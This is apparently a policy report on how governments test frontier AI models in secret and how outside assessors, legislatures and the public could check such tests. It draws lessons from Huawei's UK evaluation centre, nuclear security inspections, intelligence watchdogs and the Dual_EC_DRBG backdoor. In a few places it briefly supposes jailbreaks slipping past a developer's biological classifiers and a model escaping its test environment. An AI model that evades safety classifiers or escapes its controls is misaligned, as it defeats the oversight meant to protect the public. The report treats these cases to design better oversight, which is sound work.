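The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems that companies sell, or governments use, exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states. The word "exclusively" keeps the exclusion fairly narrow. A developer that sells the same model to a defence ministry and to the public must still meet the Act's requirements for the public product. If an army's system later goes into civilian use, the Act applies to that use.

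A version made only for intelligence agencies would probably fall outside the Act. In June 2025, for example, Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security agencies. These models refuse less often when users give them classified material. An assessor who tested only the public Claude models would learn little about how Claude Gov behaves.

SB 53 has two narrow exclusions but no general one for military uses. Its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out the "lawful activity of the federal government". The act also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. A secrecy clause in a Pentagon contract could therefore override a developer's duty to publish, without any vote in Congress. It is hard to know whether any contract does this, because governments rarely publish contracts for sensitive work.

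### What governments test and what they publish

The US testing centre, CAISI, used to publish some of its findings. In late 2024, under its old name, it released joint reports with UK AISI on tests of one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model. In September 2025 it published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It chose to publish these findings. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave the government access to major new models before and after release, but did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

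The public record then shrank quickly. On May 5, 2026, the Commerce Department announced that Google, xAI and Microsoft would also hand over new models before release. Within a week the announcement was gone from the department's website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). Unnamed people told the Wall Street Journal that in June, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented a new executive order. Hindustan Times republished the article as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI continued to test models internally.

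Trump had signed the order, number 14409, on June 2. According to the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), it set up the new testing arrangements in four steps:

1. Agencies develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
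3. Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The terms include confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements.
4. The government and the developer choose together which trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, get early access.

The order rules out compulsory licensing, so a developer can refuse to take part. It covers only cyber capabilities, so any government test of biological risks requires a separate arrangement.

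A White House official confirmed that the agencies had finished the voluntary framework by its August 1 deadline, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. Test questions could help an attacker, but it is much harder to see how the general rules of a voluntary programme would.

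By November CAISI was still publishing nothing and had no permanent leader. The administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* cites two former officials who said the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute its findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring it more attention and money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Because the center publishes nothing, outsiders would have difficulty detecting an altered finding.

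UK AISI publishes more, though selectively. In May 2024 it reported test results for five models but identified them only by colours. Its trends report of December 2025 combined results from more than 30 models, mostly without naming them. In April 2026 it published results on the cyber capabilities of a named model, Claude Mythos Preview. Readers can use the pooled results to follow the field as a whole but not to check a particular developer's system card. The detailed terms on which developers grant access are mostly private, so it is unclear how much say a developer has over whether the institute names its model.

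Tests for nuclear risks are the most secret AI safety tests. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, has tested Anthropic's models since 2024. Anthropic stated in a 2025 system card that it does not publish the results and that the agency shares only high-level metrics and guidance with the company. Even Anthropic therefore cannot fully check the tests.

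### Who may be an assessor

An assessor needs a security clearance to see classified tests, and the government decides who gets one. A federal agency or a contractor that already has clearance must sponsor an American firm before it can apply, and the firm's staff generally have to be US citizens. Cleared staff may see only the material they need for a particular task. These rules would exclude many qualified people from a field that already has too few.

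Security clearances also give the government power over an assessor's future work. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the executive branch should generally judge the merits of clearance decisions, and courts have since mostly stayed out of such disputes. An assessor who offends an agency might lose its clearance and find it hard to prove why.

The Atomic Energy Act also restricts nuclear weapons design information from the moment someone creates it, even in a private laboratory. An assessor without clearance who got a model to produce an accurate design could therefore hold restricted information without having seen a government document. This alone seems a good reason to leave tests of models' nuclear weapons knowledge to the government.

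Export rules can exclude foreign assessors even when nothing is classified. Under US law, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country can count as an export to that person's country. If controls covered a model's weights or technical details, sharing them with an assessor in London, or with an American assessor that employs an Indian engineer, might require a licence.

Export controls can also be imposed suddenly. In June 2026 the US government, citing national security, imposed them on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company said it would disable both models for all customers, according to *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026). A similar order could stop a foreign assessor partway through its work.

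### The government as customer, promoter and judge

The US government buys AI models, wants American companies to lead the world in making them, and tests whether they are dangerous. These roles can conflict. Three days after the June order, Trump directed national security agencies in a memorandum to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service. The NSA, whose director decides which models are covered, is one of those agencies. An intelligence agency that wants to use a powerful model has reasons to keep the model's weaknesses secret, and perhaps also to delay its release to others. Outsiders cannot tell whether either motive has affected a decision.

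In its dispute with Anthropic, the government used powers that no other customer has. The Pentagon wanted to use the company's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In late February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain, a label intended for suppliers that an adversary might exploit. Anthropic sued. In March, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that they were probably retaliation for the company's public stance. In April, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation.

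The Pentagon's position had some merit, because voters choose the government that commands the armed forces but have no say over a supplier's terms of use. Although the dispute was about how the military may use a model, rather than whether a safety disclosure was true, it matters here because the same administration judges Anthropic's models.

In April the White House asked a former Anthropic researcher to resign days after he began leading CAISI. Some officials believed this stemmed from the company's public feud with the government, according to the Hindustan Times, but that is their interpretation. The export controls on two Anthropic models followed in June. The models' cyber capabilities may fully explain the controls, but Anthropic could easily suspect that the feud played a part, and classified evidence would not settle the question for outsiders, who could not see it.

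On October 4 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI. The name comes from a September order that told agencies to call the technology "super intelligence". The Force is led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who from 2017 to 2020 chaired the SEC, which oversees a watchdog for auditors. The other members named so far are the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office, and Emil Michael, who leads research and engineering at the Pentagon and represented it in negotiations with Anthropic. Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* reports that the Force answers directly to Trump and his chief of staff, and that nobody is presenting it as a conventional regulator.

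The Force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the government's role, so its report is due in early February 2027 if the period began with the announcement. Its charter also requires it to review how the government learns of breaches, hacks and other incidents, and to recommend improvements under existing powers, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) adds that the Force will consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as companies.

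In November the White House said that Trump had formally established the Force. The Justice Department announced its own task force the same month to be its main contact with Clayton's group and coordinate AI investigations, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. The review of incident reporting could be useful, since developers now report to several states under different definitions. But the reported mandate does not mention independent assessors or publication, and intelligence officials have little experience with either.

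### One safeguard seen from five positions

Suppose a developer in California claims, as Anthropic did, that its safeguards keep novices from using its models to make known biological weapons. A federal agency has tested the model under a voluntary agreement, using classified knowledge of real threats. Nobody knows that the developer's classifiers are switched off for its contractors.

| Who is looking | What they can see | What they cannot see |
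|---|---|---|
| The public | The developer's rating, its list of safeguards and a description of each redaction | Test questions, detailed results and anything from the agency |
| California's legislature | The same, plus anonymised incident data and any incident reports that officials forward | The full text behind redactions, and the agency's results |
| An ordinary assessor | What its contract allows, possibly including server logs and interviews | The agency's test and the intelligence behind it |
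| A cleared assessor | The same, plus the parts of the agency's test that it needs for its task | Other classified material |
| The agency | Its own test and the intelligence behind it | The company's logs, unless the developer shares them |

The first two rows follow from California's laws. The last two are partly guesswork, because the terms of biological testing are largely secret and no public scheme yet gives private assessors of AI developers this kind of clearance.

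The agency is best placed to judge whether a model's answers would help someone build a weapon. But it would probably test the version the developer supplied, with the classifiers running, and could easily miss the contractors. An ordinary assessor who compared the company's traffic with its classifier logs could find that fault without classified information, and could publish it if the contract allowed.

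A clearance therefore helps with only part of the claim. The cleared assessor could check whether the developer's public rating is consistent with the agency's results, which no one else outside government could do, but it would have trouble reporting what it found. People with access to classified information sign lasting secrecy agreements, and many have to submit their writing for government review before publication. If the assessor thought the public rating was too optimistic, it might be able to say publicly only that it disagreed, or it might not be able to say anything.

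Members of Congress are somewhat better placed than California's legislators because congressional committees can receive classified briefings and question the agency. But members face similar limits on what they can tell voters.

### When secrecy protects the public

The best argument for secrecy is that a detailed test report can serve as instructions for an attacker. If an assessor published the questions that slipped past a biological classifier, people trying to evade it could use them. Hickok (2026), who criticizes the June order in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, concedes that a classified benchmark also keeps adversaries from working out which software attacks the government can detect. Secret questions can also be reused, since a developer cannot train its models on questions it has never seen. Companies have a separate, weaker claim to keep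 methods from competitors, which deserves protection but has little to do with public safety.

However, secrecy also creates security risks. The Congressional Research Service points out that gathering sensitive details about many models in federal systems creates an attractive target for hackers. Developers may also fail to fix weaknesses they don't know about, and Hickok warns that those without clearances may never learn how their own models performed.

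Governments and companies can also use secrecy to hide failure. In 1948 a US Air Force bomber crashed in Georgia while testing secret equipment, and three civilian engineers were among the dead. Their widows sued and asked for the accident report. The government refused on national security grounds, and in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) the Supreme Court accepted the refusal without any judge having read the report. When the engineers' families obtained it about half a century later, they found evidence of poor maintenance and little about the secret equipment. In 2005 an appeals court declined to reopen the case, partly because even minor details about the aircraft might have been sensitive in the early Cold War. Even with the full report available, the refusal can be read as hiding negligence or as protecting military secrets.

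Hickok compares the classified AI tests unfavourably with drug approvals and vehicle safety, where the government publishes its criteria and courts or experts can later examine the records. The comparison is weaker for the content of the tests, because details of an AI test could help someone cause harm in a way that details of a crash test would not. It is much more persuasive for how governments make decisions. Without revealing any test questions, a government could state who sets the threshold, how many models it has tested, how many crossed the threshold and how often officials overruled their technical staff.

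The case for secrecy also weakens once a security gap is fixed. Anthropic's account of a gap involving its contractors would have been dangerous to publish in February, but by August the gap had been fixed and the account gave attackers little to use.

### Who can challenge a redaction

SB 53 gives nobody outside the government a clear way to challenge a redaction. Only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty, and would presumably argue that an unnecessary redaction makes the published document non-compliant. The act has no procedure for reviewing redactions and does not expressly require developers to show officials the full text on request, although the Attorney General could probably demand it in an investigation. Employees who work on safety may be the most useful check, because they know what the missing passages contain. The act protects them from retaliation if they have reasonable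 cause to report a violation to the Attorney General.

SB 813 has no review procedure either. The agency can write rules for revoking the designation of an IVO that misrepresents facts in its disclosures, but revocation would punish a misleading redaction without necessarily revealing the redacted text. Unlike SB 53, SB 813 contains no public-records exemption of its own, so people might be able to request the annual report from the agency, but they would receive the version the IVO had already redacted.

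Illinois gives officials more information, because they receive the auditor's report and can compare it with the redacted public copy. The proposed FRONTIER Act would go further by letting a federal official review redactions that seem too broad.

In Europe, developers that sign the Code of Practice must give the AI Office unredacted model reports, except where national security laws require redactions. American secrecy rules could therefore reduce what the office sees. Members of the public can request documents from the European Commission, but it can withhold them to protect public security or commercial interests. Requesters can challenge a refusal in the EU's courts or complain to its ombudsman. In Britain, people can request UK AISI's records, but the government can refuse on national security grounds. They can then complain to the Information Commissioner.

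In principle, US classification has better safeguards against abuse than a developer's redactions do. A 2009 executive order forbids officials to classify information to conceal lawbreaking or administrative error, or to prevent embarrassment. Anyone can request a declassification review, and people authorised to hold the information, who could include a cleared assessor, can challenge its classification internally. Courts can also examine classified records in freedom of information lawsuits, though judges usually defer to the agency.

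When a developer cites national security to redact a disclosure under SB 53, the safeguards on official classification do not apply, because a company's redaction is not an official classification. California could require the developer to state whether a government agency asked for the redaction and, if so, which one. It could also let the Attorney General read the full text without first opening an investigation.

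## How other sectors oversee what cannot be published

Governments had to check secret work long before they tested AI models. Britain let Huawei supply its telephone networks while security-cleared engineers searched the equipment for weaknesses. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has to report on plants' defences without revealing the gaps to attackers. Both countries let a few outsiders examine their intelligence agencies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets US encryption standards, takes advice from the National Security Agency, whose work includes breaking encryption.

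### The Huawei evaluation centre

The Chinese telecommunications company Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Oxfordshire in November 2010, under an agreement with the British government. Huawei owned and funded the centre. British security experts with the highest clearances checked hardware and software there for exploitable code (Edwards, 2026, *For Britain, China remains a ‘threat’*).

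In 2013 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee objected that Huawei was in effect policing itself. The government responded in 2014 by creating an Oversight Board, chaired by a senior official of the intelligence agency GCHQ and later by the head of its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). A Huawei executive was deputy chair, and government departments and telephone companies also had seats. The board worked by consensus, but GCHQ could make the decision when members disagreed.

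Two annual reviews supported the board. The NCSC assessed the technical skill of the centre's staff. Security-cleared accountants from Ernst & Young, paid by the government, audited whether the centre controlled its own budget, hiring and purchasing, and whether Huawei's headquarters supplied what the centre asked for.

The board's verdict on Huawei worsened over time:

- In 2017 the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017) concluded that the centre had provided assurance that the risks to national security were "sufficiently mitigated".
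- In July 2018 the board lowered its level of assurance.
- In March 2019 it could give only "limited assurance", and it found "no material progress" on the previous year's problems, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019).
- In September 2020 it disclosed a flaw of "national significance", as Converge Digest reported.
- In June 2021 it found no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's engineering during 2020.

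According to Skadden's *UK government issues report on Huawei* (2019), the board attributed the defects to poor engineering and did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused them. Its members, including those from Huawei, agreed the 2019 and 2021 reports unanimously. They also decided that neither report needed a confidential annex, so the public could read the full analysis. An assessor can evidently say a lot in public about a sensitive product if it describes the quality of the work without explaining how to attack the product.

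Public criticism had a limited effect. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) records that Huawei fixed every vulnerability the centre reported in 2020, but the centre kept finding signs of the same underlying faults. An AI developer might similarly block each jailbreak an assessor demonstrates without improving the process that lets jailbreaks through.

The same report shows how a company can hamper an assessor without changing its findings. Huawei was late delivering six of the nine pieces of hardware that the centre requested in 2020, and auditors had found similar delays in earlier years. The board accepted that these delays did no harm, but was more concerned about a contractual matter that had in practice limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre examined.

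The centre also had to confirm that the source code it read matched the software in British networks. In 2020, ten years after the centre opened, Huawei met this test for eight software builds and promised to do the same for all officially released versions sold in Britain. An AI assessor could compare a digital fingerprint of the model it tested with that of the model on the developer's servers. This would show whether the weights were the same, but it would not detect a failure to run the classifiers around them, which was the fault at Anthropic.

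In July 2020 Britain announced that it would remove Huawei from its 5G networks by 2027. New US sanctions had led the NCSC to doubt that it and the centre could still provide enough assurance about some products. The centre could find bad code but could not determine whether the Chinese government might one day give Huawei orders. Edwards reports that a parliamentary inquiry that year found "clear evidence of collusion" between the company and the Chinese Communist Party's apparatus.

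The government then stopped publishing the board's reports, although Huawei's equipment was still in use. City A.M.'s *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* cites a Telegraph report that Nadine Dorries, then culture secretary, made the decision. The responsible department has since ended the board's work and replaced the board with what it calls "stronger departmental governance arrangements", according to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*. The National Security Adviser decided who received the board's reports under its terms of reference, so publication had always been voluntary.

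British ministers are seeking powers to act with even less publicity. *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* (Martin, 2026) describes amendments that would let ministers order companies in energy, health and other sectors to stop using a supplier. Ministers would have to name the company that received the order but not the supplier, and they would not have to send the supplier a copy. A supplier of AI models to hospitals could therefore lose its customers without seeing the evidence against it.

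### Nuclear security findings after 2001

Before September 2001, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published most of its inspectors' findings on plant security and withheld only details that needed protection. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2008), a campaign group, when the NRC designed its inspection system around 1999, it discussed whether such findings could help a saboteur and concluded that the limited descriptions posed no undue risk.

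After the September 11 attacks, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) removed much of the material on its website. NRC records show that by April 2002 it had restored its inspection findings and performance indicators because the public wanted them. In 2004, however, the commissioners decided to withhold security findings and indicators to keep them from adversaries. A staff paper of May 2005 added planned inspection schedules to the information to be withheld, but the commissioners had promised to keep state and local officials and other federal agencies informed.

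The commissioners of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approved a November 2004 proposal for judging the security of companies that hold nuclear materials, but did not tell the public. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Process for Releasing Commission Decision Documents* examined the proposal. The White House's unpublished framework for testing AI models raises a similar problem, because people cannot comment on a policy they have never seen.

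The NRC later restored public access to a little of what it had withheld. It began publishing the cover letters of security inspection reports, which show whether inspectors found a problem at the plant but don't describe it, according to EHS Today's *NRC Increases the Amount of Security-Related Info Released*. Congress also requires classified and public versions of a yearly report on mock attacks.

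The public version gives totals without naming plants. In 2010 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ran 24 mock attacks, and guards at two plants failed to protect their targets, eNews Park Forest reported. The public could learn that such failures were uncommon and that the NRC would inspect both plants again, but people living near either plant could not tell from the totals that it had failed.

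The NRC's secrecy made it harder for outsiders to criticize its inspectors, even though the system had weaknesses. To supply the mock attackers, the nuclear industry hired Wackenhut, a security company that also guarded nearly half of the plants. In March 2007 a former Wackenhut manager warned the NRC that guards at Peach Bottom were sleeping on duty. The NRC referred the matter to the plant's owner, which found no evidence. The NRC took stronger action in September, after a television station told it that a guard had filmed his colleagues asleep. Withholding the findings did not cause these lapses, but it made the public more dependent on the NRC, which had failed to confirm the March warning.

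Throughout this period, the NRC kept publishing findings about reactor safety. AI regulators could also separate accidents from attacks, but the boundary would be less clear. A report that a model escapes its test environment concerns safety, but an attacker could also use it to learn which controls are weak.

### Cleared watchdogs of the intelligence agencies

Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee has nine members, drawn from both houses of Parliament. The prime minister nominates them after consulting the leader of the opposition, and each house appoints its own members. They routinely see highly classified material and choose their own inquiries.

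The Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament's *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025) sets out how the committee decides what to publish:

1. The intelligence agencies check the report's facts and ask for redactions on the prime minister's behalf.
2. The committee requires them to show clearly how each passage would cause damage.
3. If the committee rejects a request and an agency expects serious damage, the head of the agency must come and argue the case in person.
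4. The prime minister reviews the result and can require further cuts after consulting the committee.

The UK Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee marks every cut with asterisks and otherwise publishes the text the prime minister received, so officials cannot quietly soften its criticism. But the prime minister makes the final decision on cuts and can delay publication. Boris Johnson did not clear the committee's report on Russia before the general election of December 2019, and the public could not read it until July 2020.

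The committee has still had influence. Its objections led to the board that supervised the Huawei centre, and its 2015 report on surveillance powers helped bring about the law that now governs them. In 2023 it published a severe assessment of the government's approach to China.

The committee's weakness is that its staff work for the Cabinet Office, parts of which it oversees. In 2013 the government agreed to a staff of about 15 and a budget of £1.84 million. By 2024–25 the Cabinet Office had cut these to nine posts and £1.425 million, while yearly spending by the organisations the committee oversees had risen by £3 billion. The committee reported that it had at times been unable to perform its legal functions. Its chairman, Lord Beamish, accused the government of having "comprehensively dismantled" the safeguards for the committee's independence, as quoted in The Record's *British intelligence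 facing ‘oversight crisis’ from government interference*. In May 2025 officials confirmed in writing that the committee could have 15 additional staff. The committee still wants an office outside the Cabinet Office, which will probably require a change in the law.

The committee's remit is also out of date. A 2013 agreement lists the organisations it oversees, but the government has since moved some security work to other departments, such as the one for business and trade. The committee cannot examine those teams, and the ordinary committees that can are not equipped to handle secrets. A law that lists the agencies an AI testing watchdog may examine could create the same gap, especially in the United States, where the testing centre and its reporting lines have changed repeatedly.

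Congress created the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) on the recommendation of the 9/11 Commission. Its five members, some of them part-time, can read classified files to judge whether counterterrorism programmes respect people's rights. In January 2014 the board concluded that the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' telephone records lacked a sound legal basis, and that it had found no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation. Congress ended the programme the next year. The public already knew about the programme when the board examined it, because Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the agency, had exposed it.

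In January 2025 the White House asked the board's three Democrats to resign and then fired them, leaving it with one member and no quorum. Two of them, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). Although the statute does not expressly limit the president's power to remove members, Judge Reggie Walton ruled on May 21 that they could be removed only for cause and ordered the two reinstated.

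The D.C. Circuit (2025), the appeals court in Washington, suspended that order in July. It then put the case on hold while the Supreme Court considered *Trump v. Slaughter* (Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues, 2025, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*). The *Slaughter* ruling makes reinstatement less likely. Under Walton's order, Felten could not have stayed beyond January 2026, so the delay alone was enough for him to lose his seat.

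The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) is still operating. In 2026 it published a report on Section 702, a law that lets intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications from US companies. Its remaining Republican, Beth Williams, was still representing it in April, according to PCLOB's *Events and Press*. The board also has a role in the safeguards that support data transfers from the European Union to the United States. Few outsiders can check its account of secret programmes, so the public has to trust its members. People have less reason to trust them when the president has removed everyone from the other party.

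### A random-number standard with a suspected back door

NIST, the parent agency of the US centre for AI testing, also sets encryption standards. Encryption depends on keys that nobody can guess, and computers create them with random-number generators. A generator holds a secret number, called its state, from which it repeatedly calculates an output and a new state. Anyone who learns the state can predict all later outputs and the keys made from them.

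The generator Dual_EC_DRBG used two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q. Multiplying such a point by a number is easy, but working out the number from the result is practically impossible. In simplified form, a generator with state s makes these two calculations:

output = s × Q

next state = s × P

Someone who sees the output cannot work out s. But if whoever chose the points knows a number d for which P = d × Q, they can multiply the output by d to get d × s × Q, which equals s × P, the next state. The generator removed 16 bits from each output, so they would also have to try about 65,000 possibilities, which a computer can do quickly. To everyone else, the numbers would still look random enough to use.

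In 2006, NIST published Dual EC DRBG, an algorithm supplied by the NSA, despite experts' concerns. In 2007, two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed publicly how a back door in it could work, but NIST kept the standard. In the presentation *NIST VCAT Report and Dual EC DRBG*, NIST cryptographer John Kelsey (2014) acknowledged that the algorithm came from the NSA and that, in hindsight, NIST had many reasons to reject or change it.

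News reports in 2013, based on documents Snowden leaked, suggested that the NSA had planted the back door. Nobody has published the number d, so the suspicion is well founded but unproven. NIST told people to stop using the generator and dropped it in April 2014, according to FCW's *Panel recommends NIST declare independence from NSA* (2014).

A back door can also serve people other than its designer. In 2015 Juniper Networks disclosed that someone had tampered with the software in its firewalls, which used the same generator. Researchers found that the intruder had replaced Juniper's version of Q with another point, probably one whose secret number the intruder knew.

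A NIST advisory committee reviewed the affair with help from a panel of outside experts. *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find* (Computerworld, 2014) reported the reviewers' finding that NIST had too few cryptographers of its own and had trusted the NSA too much. They advised NIST to hire more experts and work more closely with universities and industry. They said NIST could still ask the NSA for advice but had to be able to "assess it and reject it when warranted" (The Register, 2014).

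A 2002 law directs NIST to consult the NSA and other agencies. Access Now, a digital rights group, noted that the outside experts had asked only for less interdependence between NIST and the NSA. Representative Alan Grayson went further and proposed to ban spending on such consultations. A complete ban would have protected NIST from bad advice, but it would also have cut NIST off from the NSA's great expertise in cryptography.

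### Reports in layers

The nuclear and intelligence watchdogs give different readers different amounts of detail. An assessor could divide its report in the same way if it found that certain requests get past an AI developer's biological classifiers.

| Reader | What the reader receives |
|---|---|
| The public | That a serious fault exists or existed, how long it lasted, whether the developer has fixed it, and a mark wherever text is missing |
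| A legislative committee | The same, plus who could have exploited the fault and why nobody noticed it |
| The regulator | The full report, with test results and server logs |
| Cleared staff at a security agency | The full report, plus a comparison with classified intelligence |

Whoever prepares the public version can leave out important information without readers knowing. The British committee makes this harder by publishing the original text with the cuts marked, rather than a separately written summary.

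The United States had more than 60 nuclear plant sites in 2010, enough for regulators to publish totals that don't identify individual plants. There are so few AI developers that the public part of an assessment would usually have to name the company and withhold the technical details. The Huawei reports did this successfully, and naming the company also gives it a stronger reason to fix the fault.

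### Clearances for outside assessors

At the Huawei centre, staff with security clearance produced detailed findings that the board could discuss in public. It was a substantial operation for one company, with 39 staff at the end of 2020. New recruits typically waited six months for clearance and worked under escort in the meantime. In 2018 the clearance requirements ruled out a significant number of applicants, and one person already hired failed the vetting. An AI developer may replace its leading model in less time than it takes a new assessor to get clearance.

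An AI scheme could reduce clearance delays by clearing only a small team for the classified part of an assessment. Uncleared specialists could do the rest, because server logs, interviews and most tests do not involve state secrets. The government would still control the small team's clearances.

The team's public summary also needs protection. The public stopped seeing the Huawei board's findings when ministers stopped publishing them, although the centre's work continued. A law could require the assessors to publish a conclusion by a fixed date, even if only on whether the developer's public rating was consistent with the classified evidence. This would not disclose test questions, but it might sometimes show that a model is more dangerous than its developer admits, and a government would have to accept that in advance.

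### An outside ruling on redactions

None of the watchdogs described here can overrule a government that insists on secrecy. The British committee comes closest, because agency heads must defend their requests for cuts in person. This probably discourages trivial requests, but the prime minister can still impose a cut.

In the United States, the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel hears appeals about classified documents. It has released most of the documents it has ruled on, in whole or in part, which suggests that agencies often classify too much. Its members are senior officials from departments that classify documents themselves. Appeals can take years, so under a similar system for AI, someone could win an appeal about a model after the developer had withdrawn it.

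Companies' redactions under California's AI laws are easier to review because they are not official classifications. A state could let a judge or an independent arbiter read the full text and rule within, say, 30 days. The arbiter would need technical advisers who did not work for the developer. The small number of developers helps here, because a small office could handle the documents. The arbiter could not order the release of information that a federal agency had properly classified.

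### Release after a set time

A fixed release date keeps new information secret for a limited time. US rules automatically declassify many historical records after 25 years, with exceptions for the most sensitive. That delay suits historians but would be far too long for supervising AI companies. Software security researchers use much shorter delays. Google's Project Zero, for example, generally gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details.

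AI faults vary in how long they stay dangerous. An account of a faulty safeguard soon becomes harmless once the safeguard is repaired, but a model's accurate instructions for making a pathogen would remain dangerous for decades, even after the developer withdrew the model. The release date should therefore apply to the account of what went wrong, while the hazardous content stays secret. If the developer has published the model's weights, however, an account of a fault can stay dangerous after the repair, because people can still exploit the fault in copies the developer cannot recall.

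Governments may also ignore or postpone a release. Britain's intelligence committee finished its report on Iran in November 2023, but pre-publication checks were still under way in March 2025, partly because of an election. A legal deadline would be harder to ignore if the assessor could publish without further permission once the deadline passed. An agency that wanted more time would have to ask a court or an arbiter for an extension and disclose the request.

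### Separating standards from security agencies

The NIST review's advice depends on expertise more than on organisational structure. A standards body with its own cryptographers could have rejected Dual_EC_DRBG while remaining on good terms with the NSA. Without them, even a body separate from the NSA would still have had to trust what the NSA told it.

Many leading AI experts work at companies and universities, so a standards body has more sources for a second opinion than it would if a military agency had a monopoly on expertise. But many of these experts are paid by the developers whose models the standards would cover. Intelligence agencies also know things about real attackers that company and university experts don't, and a standards body that ignored the agencies might test for the wrong threats.

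Secrecy creates a more serious difficulty because outsiders cannot examine a classified test of an AI model. Shumow and Ferguson could examine the random-number standard because NIST had published it. If an agency set a classified test's passing score low to help a favoured company, or high to make a rival fail, only people it had cleared could notice. NIST could publish its general method and scoring rules while keeping the questions secret. It would also need its own cleared staff with the authority to examine the questions and refuse to endorse the test.
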